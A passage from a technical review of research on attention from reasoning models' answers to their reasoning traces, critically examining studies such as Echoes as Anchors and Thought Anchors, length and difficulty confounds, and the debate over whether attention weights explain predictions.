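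The bottom two rows depend heavily on how many solutions are correct to begin with. In the random set, about 87 percent of all solutions were correct, so the 98 percent for solutions with the pattern is an improvement of only about 11 points. A missing pattern is also a weaker warning sign there than in the balanced set. About a third of the random solutions without the pattern were correct, compared with only 4 percent in the balanced set, largely because the random set has many more correct solutions. In ordinary use, where the model is usually right, discarding every GSM8K answer without the pattern would throw away about one correct answer for every two wrong ones.

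On the random set, predicting "correct" whenever the pattern appears is right in 182 of 197 cases, or 92 percent, compared with 87 percent for predicting "correct" every time.

There are few unusual cases, so their rates are uncertain. Of the 26 incorrect solutions, 12 percent show the pattern, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 29 percent. A third of the solutions without the pattern were correct, with a range of about 21 to 51 percent. Chen and colleagues do not describe these 12 correct solutions, which could be terse answers, lucky guesses or something else.

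Annotators also judged the maps by eye, and the paper does not say whether they knew which answers were correct. They may well have known, because each of the four categories combines correctness and pattern in one label. If so, an annotator who expected wrong answers to look messy could have labelled doubtful maps to match. Even an annotator who wasn't told may have noticed a mistake while reading the trace to find its semantic anchors. The annotators agreed in 297 of 300 cases, which could mean that the pattern is obvious, but they would also tend to agree if they all knew which answers were correct.

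### Three wrong answers

All the averaged maps in the paper show correct solutions. For wrong answers, Chen and colleagues give three individual examples, all from R1-Llama-8B, and report that most incorrect GSM8K solutions have similarly irregular and fragmented attention.

One example is a GSM8K problem that asks how many years it takes before a lemon tree starts to earn its owner money. Another, from MATH500, asks for the value of a bond after five years of compound interest. In both heatmaps, the bright regions are scattered and the centroids form a nearly vertical line. Trace position runs from left to right, so as the model writes its answer, the average position it attends to in the trace hardly changes.

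Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has not committed to one line of solution. But evenly spread attention also keeps the centroid in place, so the plot alone does not show that the model is switching between lines of solution. A later section examines their view that the pattern reflects certainty.

In the third example, unusually, the trace ends with the right result but the answer is still wrong. Grady has 20 red and 15 blue cubes and gives Gage two-fifths of the red ones and a third of the blue ones. The question is how many cubes Gage has in total if "Gage had 10 red numbered cubes and 12 blue numbered cubes." If Gage had these cubes before the gift, he ends up with 18 + 17 = 35, which is the reference answer. If he had them afterwards, the total is 22.

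The trace alternates between the two readings, with many uses of "wait", and reaches 22 several times. Near the end, it switches to 35 on the grounds that 22 would leave the fractions unused and the problem is probably meant to use all the steps. In the answer, however, Gage has 10 red and 12 blue cubes *after* the gift, which is the reading that leads to 22. The answer's attention is spread thinly over the trace, with a few bright spots near the problem statement, and its centroid moves back and forth within one region.

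Chen and colleagues interpret this as a failure to consolidate a noisy trace. The wording of the trace suggests a complementary explanation. Most of the trace supports 22, and the model changes to 35 based on a guess about what the problem setter intended. An answer that drew on the whole trace, without giving special weight to its last lines, could easily be 22. In this explanation, the attention is scattered because the trace itself is inconclusive.

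The team says such mismatches are rare. In most wrong solutions, the error is presumably already in the trace, and the answer repeats it. Disordered attention during the answer cannot have caused a mistake the model made before the answer began. In those cases, a confused trace more likely leads to both the wrong result and the irregular attention map.

If the diagonal comes from the answer restating the solution, a disorganized trace would disrupt it too. A trace in which the model tries three approaches and abandons two has no single sequence of steps to restate, and it is also more likely to end in a mistake.

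### Trace length and problem difficulty

Length is a serious rival explanation for Chen and colleagues' result, because wrong answers tend to follow long traces and the study did not compare correct and incorrect solutions of similar length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 math problems and kept the problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On the same problem, wrong responses were on average 5,910 tokens longer than right ones for R1-Qwen-7B and 5,541 tokens longer for R1-Qwen-1.5B. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same tendency in nearly all the models it tested. The tendency held well below the maximum length, so it does not come only from responses that ran out of space.

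The link between length and accuracy is stronger in some models than in others. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) sorted 450 responses to MATH-500 problems from each of four models into ten groups by length. R1-Qwen-7B was right 91 percent of the time in the third-shortest group but only 24 percent in the longest, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 84 percent of the time in its longest group. Zhai and colleagues suggest that R1 and its distilled model write unusually long traces when they are struggling, while the Qwen3 model writes long traces as a matter of style. R1-Llama-8B, which supplied all of Chen and colleagues' annotated solutions, learned from R1's examples as R1-Qwen-7B did, so its long traces probably also indicate difficulty. The accuracy gap between its shorter and longer traces may be smaller on GSM8K, where it writes shorter traces.

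Trace length can change an attention map even if the model reads every trace in the same way. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so the average weight falls as tokens are added. Suppose one trace token has a score 3 points above all the others, which have equal scores. Softmax gives it about 17 percent of the attention when there are 100 other tokens, but only 1 percent when there are 2,000. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of tokens *n* grows. The paper also reports that heads in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, spread their attention more widely as the input to a simple maximum-finding task got longer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) restates the result in terms of entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread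 and must approach its maximum as *n* grows.

The effect on the geometric scores is uneven. If an answer's centroid follows the diagonal exactly, spreading three-quarters of each token's attention evenly over the trace makes the centroid move only from about 0.38 to 0.63. The correlation stays at 1, but the diagonal score drops from 1 to 0.78, and the bright line on the heatmap fades. An annotator could reasonably call such a map diffuse. But length alone would not make the centroid jump around, so it explains the diffuse maps better than the irregular ones.

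Difficulty also confounds the comparison, since hard questions produce both more wrong answers and longer traces with more changes of approach. Comparing solutions to different questions cannot separate these effects from differences in how the model attends to its trace. It would help to sample the same question many times, as *ShorterBetter* does, and compare attention in right and wrong solutions matched for length.

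### What a fuller statistical test would report

The AUC is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The annotators' yes-or-no judgements give an AUC of about 0.91 on the random set and 0.94 on the balanced set. Chen and colleagues devised the SRQ score to select examples for a steering method. They report no AUC for it, although they could have computed one from the 875 correct and 875 incorrect solutions they ranked for that purpose.

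Any such figure would need a baseline, such as trace length. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, the length of the reasoning chain alone predicted errors with an AUC of 0.69. If trace length did as well for R1-Llama-8B, a researcher could get much of the same predictive accuracy without recording any attention. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026), which studies how much the answer attends to the question and to the model's restatement of it, at least compares correct and wrong traces at each of the first 32 answer positions and plots the standard errors.

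Noël's study is a useful comparison because it includes many of the missing checks. Noël treats attention as a network, with tokens as points and attention weights as links, and measures how well connected the network is and how smoothly the model's internal vectors vary across it. Noël ran seven ordinary language models over 454 mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. In every model, the best measure separated valid from invalid proofs with a Cohen's *d* of at least 2.09. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and by convention 0.8 is large.

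When Noël also chose the measure, layer and threshold on one part of the data and tested them on another, accuracy was 83 to 86 percent, compared with 57 percent for calling every proof invalid. With a threshold fitted to the data, accuracy was at least 87 percent in each of five length groups. Separation was weaker for complex proofs, with *d* falling from 6.69 for one-step proofs to 1.31 for those with seven or more steps.

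Even these results are probably too favourable. People wrote the valid proofs and models wrote the invalid ones, so the measures could have picked up style rather than validity. When Noël deleted steps from human proofs or inserted wrong lemmas, which kept the style the same, *d* was 1.10. Noël also relabelled 33 to 51 proofs per model as valid after the method disagreed with the original label, which raises the method's apparent accuracy. In an audit of 51 such proofs, about 65 percent had failed the computer check for technical reasons alone.

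The result most relevant to reasoning traces is that *d* fell to 0.78 on 227 informal, ordinary-language solutions to math problems, in the one model tested. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, close to the figure for chain length in *When Thinking Hurts*. Noël measured attention within the whole text rather than from an answer to its trace, so the SRQ score could perform better. But the drop is a reason to expect a signal visible in clean cases to weaken in informal reasoning.

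### Where the finding applies

Chen and colleagues note several limits of their work. It requires open models, and the best layers may differ between architectures. The semantic scores depend on labels from other language models, which cost money and can be wrong. Reading the trace better also helps little when the trace is fundamentally mistaken or lacks key steps.

They also restrict their claims to quantitative reasoning, where they say the pattern appears most consistently, and leave open whether other subjects show the same pattern. The human annotations cover only one model on grade-school word problems, whose solutions usually consist of a few calculations in a fixed order. A discussion of several considerations, or a story planned in the trace, need not follow the trace from start to finish, so a lack of forward drift there might be unrelated to quality.

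## Attention to restated questions and planning sentences

Chen and colleagues describe semantic anchors, passages that attract attention while the model writes its answer. Other teams have measured attention to similar passages, such as restated questions and plans, but nearly always from later text in the trace. Their results show what a model attends to while it is still reasoning, which may differ from what it attends to when it answers.

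### Traces that open by restating the question

A thinking model often begins its trace by restating the question. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues call this an "Echo of Prompt" and estimate that it occurs in 71 to 86 percent of GSM8K traces from three open models. They propose that the echo helps the model keep its attention on the problem.

In the paper, "answer tokens" are all the tokens of the generated trace, and the "answer prefix" is its opening. The paper therefore measures attention from the trace to its own opening, not from a final answer to the trace.

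R1-Llama-8B solved 819 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. In layers 7 to 18, the opening received an average of 14.45 percent of the attention in correct traces and 11.58 percent in wrong ones. Cohen's *d* was 0.83 and the AUC was about 0.72.

An AUC of 0.72 is not much help in judging a single answer. If the scores of correct and incorrect traces follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 66 percent of traces correctly, compared with 62 percent for calling every trace correct. About 76 percent of the traces above the cut-off would be correct, but only 54 percent of those below it would be wrong.

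### Whether the echo explains the gap

Trace length could produce much of this gap, since wrong traces tend to be longer and Hao and colleagues did not match the two groups by length. If every token spread its attention evenly over the trace so far, an opening of 100 tokens would receive 33 percent of the attention on average in a trace of 1,000 tokens, but 26 percent in a trace of 1,400. The two groups differ by about the same ratio.

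The team checked whether the result depended on how they estimated the length of each opening. They repeated the measurement with fixed-length openings and averaged it over all layers.

| Length of opening | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 32 tokens | 10.61% | 8.42% | 2.19 |
| First 64 tokens | 16.78% | 13.94% | 2.83 |
| First 128 tokens | 20.51% | 19.43% | 1.08 |

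Correct traces have the higher figure in every row. But subtracting the second row from the third shows that tokens 65 to 128 received more attention in wrong traces (5.5 percent) than in correct ones (3.7 percent), so the extra attention in correct traces goes to the first 64 tokens. Differences in trace length alone do not explain this, because if attention were spread evenly over each trace, the gap would keep growing as more opening tokens were counted.

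The fixed-length figures are also hard to reconcile with the main analysis. The paper reports an average echo of about 219 tokens, and an opening of that length must receive at least as much attention as its first 128 tokens. But the figure in the main analysis is only 10.64 percent for correct traces over all layers, about the same as for the first 32 tokens. Either the openings in the attention analysis were much shorter than 219 tokens, or the two calculations differ in some other way.

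Traces without an echo give a stronger reason to doubt that the echo is responsible. The team found 334 such traces and reported last-layer attention to their openings.

| Trace | Correct | Wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with an echo | 13.74% | 10.46% | 3.28 |
| Has no echo | 13.28% | 9.87% | 3.41 |

The gap between correct and wrong traces is just as large without an echo, and having an echo makes a difference of only about half a point. Traces with an echo were correct 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.2 percent for traces without one, but the team notes that it did not match the two groups for difficulty.

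Hao and colleagues use attention to the original question as a "negative control", a measurement that should show no effect if their explanation is right. It separates the groups less well than attention to the opening does, but still separates them, especially in the early layers.

| Layers | Opening: *d* | Opening: AUC | Question: *d* | Question: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
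| 7–18 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 19–31 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The paper's text describes the early layers as "nearly overlapping" for the two groups and places the effect in the middle layers. The table does not support this, since the effect on the opening is almost the same size at every depth. A difference in trace length would affect attention to both the opening and the question, possibly in all layers.

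One of the team's tests avoids the length problem. It compares correct and wrong traces at each of the first 32 positions, where the length of the rest of the trace cannot matter because a token attends only to earlier text. Correct traces attended significantly more to the opening at 10 positions, and wrong traces attended significantly more to the question at 22. Chance would produce one or two such results in 32 tests, although neighbouring positions are not independent. Question length could still affect the results, because a longer question has more tokens to attend to and may also be harder. Over the whole trace, however, correct traces attended to the question slightly more than wrong ones in layers 7 to 18, at 12.17 percent against 11.51 percent.

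The wrong traces may also differ in kind from those in the self-reading study. R1-Llama-8B scored 62 percent on GSM8K here but 85.8 percent in Chen and colleagues' tests, so many of the 500 failures are probably on problems the model can solve. In some cases, the trace could have run out of space, or the exact-match scoring could have rejected the answer because of its form. An attention score that picks out such failures would provide little evidence about mistakes in reasoning.

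### Sending the model back to the question

Hao and colleagues also ran an experiment on traces that had led to wrong GSM8K answers. They took a version of each trace without an echo, cut it off halfway and let the model continue, with or without the inserted text "now I need to look back at the question again:". Both conditions used the same question, first half of the trace, sampling settings and random seeds.

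| Model | Correct without the phrase | Correct with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 15.85% | 26.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.34% | 29.27% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 10.56% | 10.56% |

The phrase helped both thinking models but not Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no training in reasoning. The team takes this as a sign that a model has to learn to use such a reminder. The paper gives no sample sizes, but the four percentages for the thinking models are all consistent with 164 traces per model. If so, the phrase added 17 correct answers for R1-Llama-8B and 13 for Qwen3-8B, and chance could account for part of the smaller gain.

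The experiment shows that the inserted text can change the outcome, but not that attention is the reason. Besides giving the model new tokens to attend to, the phrase changes which continuation is likely and may interrupt a line of reasoning that was going wrong. "Wait, let me start over" might have worked as well. Testing attention itself would require keeping the text the same and changing only the attention weights.

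The team also compared adding a reminder and the full question after R1-Llama-8B's initial reasoning with adding generic words such as "So" and "Hmm". The model did better with the reminder and question on MATH-500 and a set of competition problems. This suggests that the content of the added text matters, but again the team changed the text.

Fine-tuning models on two nearly identical sets of solutions, one with echoes and one without, gave mixed results. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.2 percent after training with echoes and 90.8 percent without them. R1-Llama-8B, the model in the attention analysis, scored lower after training with echoes under strict scoring (78.2 against 80.5 percent) and about the same under lenient scoring.

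### Sentences that later sentences attend to

Passages other than a restated question might also guide the rest of a trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared many kinds of sentences in traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger relative of R1-Qwen-7B. They chose ten math problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as making a plan, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing doubt.

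The team averaged each head's token weights into a table of sentence-to-sentence weights, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread this attention widely, while others concentrated it on a few sentences. The team measured the concentration by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest, and called the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads".

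The kurtosis of these heads was fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. Randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

Receiver heads attended most to sentences that made plans, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work. They attended very little to calculations, although these were the most common type of sentence. The same ranking appeared in R1-Llama-8B, the model that supplied the annotated self-reading solutions. Unlike in the 14-billion-parameter model, however, the receiver heads in R1-Llama-8B were not concentrated in late layers.

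#### What happens when a sentence changes

Bogdan and colleagues wanted to know whether the sentences that attract attention also influence the outcome, so they built a separate measure that does not use attention at all. For a sentence $S_i$, they let the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence, which gave it the chance to write a different sentence $T_i$. They also let it continue 100 times from just after $S_i$. They then discarded the replacements that meant much the same as the original and compared the final answers:

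$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here *A′* is the final answer after a replacement, *A* is the final answer after the original sentence, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions of answers differ. A sentence scores high if the model tends to reach different answers without it.

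One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five hexadecimal digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its fourteenth sentence, the model proposes converting the number to decimal. The share of continuations that reach 19 jumps at this point, although the model has not yet calculated anything. Stopping the model there and demanding an answer, rather than letting it continue, would have made the sentence look unimportant.

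Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty had high importance across the 20 traces, and calculations had less. The lower importance of calculations makes sense because a model that has settled on a plan will usually carry out the same calculation again. Sentences that set up the problem had moderately high importance, which is some indirect evidence that restating a question matters.

Self-checking sentences received a lot of attention from receiver heads but had low importance. A model has often settled on an answer by the time it checks its work, so the check may receive later attention without changing the result.

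#### A modest agreement with attention

The team also used the same resampling runs to measure how much each sentence changed the chance that particular later sentences would appear. This influence correlated with the attention the sentence received from receiver heads, with an average Spearman's ρ of 0.22 and a positive correlation in 18 of the 20 traces. Spearman's ρ compares rankings, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

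A rank correlation of 0.22 is low, because it means that one ranking accounts for about 5 percent (0.22 squared) of the variation in the other. Random variation between the 100 continuations lowers the correlation somewhat. Bogdan and colleagues explain that position also affects the attention scores in two opposing ways. Later in a trace, attention is divided among more sentences, but a late sentence is also closer to everything that follows it. The direction of the result is consistent, but nobody could reliably identify the influential sentences in a single trace from attention alone.

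In a third method, attention suppression, the team blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated with the resampling results at 0.20 (0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart) and with the receiver-head scores at 0.19.

Suppressing attention to a sentence comes closer to a causal test than recorded attention weights do, because it shows what changes when the model cannot attend to that sentence directly as it predicts later text. But it also puts the model in a situation that never arose in training, and some of the change could come from that disruption rather than from losing the sentence's content. The method also measures effects on the predicted text of the trace, so it does not show whether the final answer needs the sentence.

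Switching off receiver heads gave limited evidence of their importance. On 32 problems, the model's accuracy was 64 percent with all heads working. Disabling 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or other heads from the same layers. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy to 28 percent for receiver heads and 37 percent for the comparison heads. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than others, but the test removes everything those heads do, including any work unrelated to the sentences they favour.

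### Planning tokens and anchor tokens

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) analyzed single tokens rather than sentences. For GSM8K problems, they used Qwen3-4B-Base, which is not a thinking model, so its responses have no separate trace and answer.

The team ranked heads by how far back they attend on average. They took the 30 percent with the shortest range as local heads and the 30 percent with the longest as global heads, then averaged the weights within each group. Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) uses the local heads to measure how far back a token looks:

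$$\mathrm{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \bar{A}^{\mathrm{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

The weight $\bar{A}^{\mathrm{loc}}_{t,s}$ is the attention from token *t* back to token *s*. The window *W* caps the distance between them, and the team set it to 10. If a token places half its attention on the previous token, 30 percent on the one before that and 20 percent on a token 40 places back, its WAAD is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.1. WAAD tends to be low inside a familiar phrase and to rise when the model starts a new one.

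Future attention influence (FAI) uses the global heads and looks in the other direction. It is the average attention that a token receives from later ones:

$$\mathrm{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} \bar{A}^{\mathrm{glob}}_{t,s}$$

The set $\mathcal{T}(s)$ contains the response tokens between 10 and 100 places after *s*. According to Li and colleagues, tokens with high FAI, the "anchors", often belong to definitions, intermediate results or decisions.

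The two measures form what the team calls a "preplan-and-anchor" pattern, in which a token with high WAAD introduces a new step and an anchor appears at the same place or just after it. On 70 questions, 53 percent of anchors (FAI peaks) fit this pattern, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. The anchors also overlap with the tokens that receiver heads favour. Peaks from the two kinds of head coincided 61 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent expected by chance.

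Li and colleagues tested whether anchors influence the rest of the response by replacing single tokens with other likely tokens and letting the model continue. They compared the new and old continuations by Jaccard similarity, the number of words the two share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.53 after changes at high-FAI tokens and 0.63 after changes at low-FAI tokens, and the high-FAI change had the larger effect in 87 percent of trials. This supports using FAI to find influential tokens. But the test replaces words without altering the attention mechanism, so the attention could simply mark places where a different word changes the rest of the solution.

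#### Using the metrics in training

The measures also proved useful in reinforcement learning. In the standard method that Li and colleagues started from, a model generates several responses to a question and a checker marks each one right or wrong. Every token in a response receives the same credit or blame. They changed this by multiplying the credit or blame by 1.5 for selected tokens. They tried it with planning tokens, anchors, and a combination that passes part of an anchor's bonus back to the token that introduced the anchor.

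| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Average score on five math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Equal credit | 39.4 |
| Bonus for random tokens | 39.6 |
| Bonus for tokens the model was uncertain about | 40.1 |
| Bonus for planning tokens | 41.3 |
| Bonus for anchors | 42.1 |
| Combined bonus | 43.2 |
| Combined bonus, given to the lowest-ranked tokens | 32.5 |

The random and lowest-ranked conditions are good controls because they show that the gain depends on which tokens get the bonus. The combined method also raised R1-Llama-8B's average score from 47.3 to 49.3, on a slightly different set of benchmarks. These results require only that attention help locate tokens worth reinforcing, not that it explain the reasoning. Li and colleagues likewise say they do not treat attention maps as "complete causal decompositions of reasoning".

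### Whether these are the same anchors

All four teams use the word "anchor", but they measure attention from different parts of the text.

| Study | Where the attention comes from | What tends to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The final answer | Constraints, plans, reflections, conclusions |
| *Echoes as Anchors* | The whole trace | The opening, by design |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Later sentences, mostly in the trace | Plans, doubts, checks |
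| Li and colleagues | Tokens 10 to 100 places later | Definitions, intermediate results, decisions |

Plans appear in two of the lists, and the reflections in the self-reading study probably include many of the doubts and checks in *Thought Anchors*. A restated question usually contains the problem's constraints. In one correct trace that Hao and colleagues examined, attention to the restated question fell mainly on quantities and key nouns such as "16" and "eggs", much as one would expect of an anchor.

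The lists differ most on results. Receiver heads give little attention to calculations, but an answer has to state the results of those calculations, and conclusions are among the anchors that answers attend to. The difference could arise because a plan helps determine what the model does next while it is reasoning, whereas once it starts the answer, it needs the results and may need the plan only to arrange the explanation. FAI cannot test this because it counts attention from at most 100 tokens away, and an answer can begin thousands of tokens after the plan.

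R1-Llama-8B would suit a direct comparison because the self-reading study, *Echoes as Anchors* and *Thought Anchors* all include it. One could find the sentences that its receiver heads attend to most within the trace, then measure how much the answer attends to them, controlling for length and position. A close match would suggest that the same passages guide both the reasoning and the answer. If the answer mostly attended to results instead, attention within the trace would be a poor guide to what the answer uses.

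## Whether attention follows the content of the trace or only its position

The diagonals, anchors and SRQ scores all come from attention weights. A large weight on a passage of the trace may mean that the model uses the passage to produce the answer. But the passage could also add almost nothing to the head's output, or the head could attend to that part of the trace regardless of its content.

### Weight and influence

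The output of an attention head is a weighted sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it as

$$y_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, and $f(x_j)$ is the result of applying the head's value and output matrices to it. Token *j* contributes $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, so the size of its contribution is its attention weight $a_{ij}$ times the norm (length) of $f(x_j)$.

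Suppose an answer token attends to a comma in the trace with a weight of 0.6 and to a number in the trace with a weight of 0.1. The comma's transformed vector has a norm of 0.1 and the number's has a norm of 2, so the comma contributes 0.06 to the output and the number contributes 0.2. On a heatmap of the weights, the comma would look six times as important as the number, although the number contributes more than three times as much. Attention sinks are an extreme case of this mismatch between weight and contribution.

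Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weights with vector norms in BERT, an older Google model that analyses text rather than generating it, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. For the special token that separates two paragraphs, the rank correlation was −0.69, so a large weight usually came with a small norm. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and only −0.06 for other tokens. Common words also tended to have small norms, though their weights were no smaller than those of rare words.

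Within a head, norms typically varied by about 22 percent around their average, but in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. So in BERT, attention weights were a tolerable guide for most ordinary words but a poor one for markers and punctuation. Reasoning traces contain a lot of punctuation, and the figures may not be the same for thinking models.

The team's other experiment more closely resembles an answer restating a trace. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and used attention to work out which German word each English word came from. Value-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the norm, gave more accurate matches than weights alone. When the model had just processed "a" and was about to write "student", attention focused on "ein" in earlier layers and on "Schüler" in later ones. If thinking models behave similarly, the heatmap row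 labelled with one answer token may partly reflect the choice of the next.

Value-weighted attention still leaves out direction. Two contributions of norm 0.2 cancel if they point in opposite directions, and later layers may not use what a head has added. The measure describes what a head writes to the residual stream, but that alone doesn't show what affects the answer.

A trace position holds information from earlier text as well as from the word written there. In the triangle problem, the vector at the final "30" contains information from the question and the earlier steps. An answer token that attends to it could be retrieving the sum, a detail of the question, or both. Information from the trace can also reach an answer token indirectly, through earlier answer tokens.

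### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about these problems before thinking models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results concern a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model bases its prediction on that average.

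Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. The agreement was weak. On film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.37 with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. In a simpler model that did not mix information between words, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They therefore suspected that the recurrent network caused the weak agreement, since each of its vectors can contain information from the whole text.

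They also searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and an alternative set highlighted "was", but the model gave a score of 0.01 with both. A reader shown the alternative weights would draw a quite different conclusion about what the model had relied on. One exception was hospital notes that indicated diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are decisive in such notes.

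Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. The search bypassed those parameters and chose new weights for each text separately. An average film review has 179 words, and the weights had to reproduce only one number, so it is hardly surprising that many combinations work.

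They proposed four tests of their own. One replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrained the model. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so those tasks could not be used to test whether attention explains anything. Another retrained the model from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. On the diabetes data they varied a great deal for negative cases, which makes the alternative weights found there less remarkable.

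In a third test, the team trained an adversary, a complete model meant to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights across the whole dataset. On film reviews, its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale from 0 to about 0.69, yet its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.905 against the original's 0.902. Very different weights could therefore produce equally good predictions even when the model was kept whole.

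In the remaining test, the team checked whether the weights contain useful information about the words by giving the weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. The table shows the model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
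| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. Learned attention therefore carries information about which words matter, even though other patterns could have supported the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that it can offer a plausible explanation, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the "one true, faithful interpretation".

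The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and later work has not settled the remaining disagreement. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes both positions as based mainly on experiments and cites an argument that the right position depends heavily on the task.

### What carries over to thinking models

Neither paper studied models that generate text, and in some ways attention should be more informative in those models. A BiLSTM can pass information along the text without its attention layer, which helps explain why equal weights sometimes did so well, whereas a transformer can pass information between positions only through attention. A model that writes an answer also has to choose among many thousands of tokens, so fewer weight patterns should lead to the same output than in a yes-or-no task. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the most open-ended task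 in the earlier study, answering questions about news articles, was also among the hardest to manipulate. But many answer tokens, such as the "is" in "the perimeter is", are easy to predict from the words just before them, so the weights on the trace may matter very little for those tokens.

Each layer of a transformer mixes information across positions again, which makes the problem of mixed information worse. When a middle-layer head attends to a trace token, many earlier layers have already added information from other positions to that token's representation.

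Different attention weights can also produce the same output. If a head's value vectors have 128 numbers each and the context has 2,000 tokens, keeping the head's output the same puts 128 constraints on the weights, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 adds one more. That leaves at least 1,871 independent ways to change the weights slightly without changing the output. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a technique by Brunner and colleagues for dealing with the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, alongside the correction for vector size. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that the formal case against attention weights is mistaken. It computes "efficient attention", which keeps only the components that affect the output, and reports that efficient attention has a causal role in tasks that require context.

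A heatmap of attention from the answer to the reasoning can contain information about which passages matter, but the model might have given the same answer with a different attention pattern. So researchers need a comparison that shows what the pattern depends on.

### Shuffling the trace

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty shuffled the sentences of a model's reasoning and compared attention from the final answer token before and after. If the token simply attends to the region where reasoning usually appears, shuffling should not change its attention. Basu and Chakraborty knew of no earlier study that had used this control.

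They tested R1-Qwen-7B, which they call "DeepSeek-R1", and two Qwen3 models with 8 and 0.6 billion parameters. The five tasks were math problems (GSM8K), film-review sentiment (SST-2), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and medical questions (MedQA), with 50 examples of each. Their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the text they shuffled may not exactly match what a thinking model writes between its think tags.

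The results are hard to interpret because the paper never defines the "attention drop" it reports. One of the values is −2 percent, so the drop must be some kind of difference, not the share of attention that the trace receives. Basu and Chakraborty recorded attention at each layer, so they may mean a fall from one layer to another, but they do not give the layers or a formula. On that reading, a larger drop for the real trace would mean that attention to it falls more steeply when the sentences are in order. This would show that order affects attention, but it would be a strange measure of how closely the model follows the text.

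The main result is the gap between the drops for the real and shuffled traces. For R1-Qwen-7B on film reviews, for example, the drop was 26 percent with the real trace and 7 percent with the shuffled one, a gap of 19 points.

| Task | R1-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
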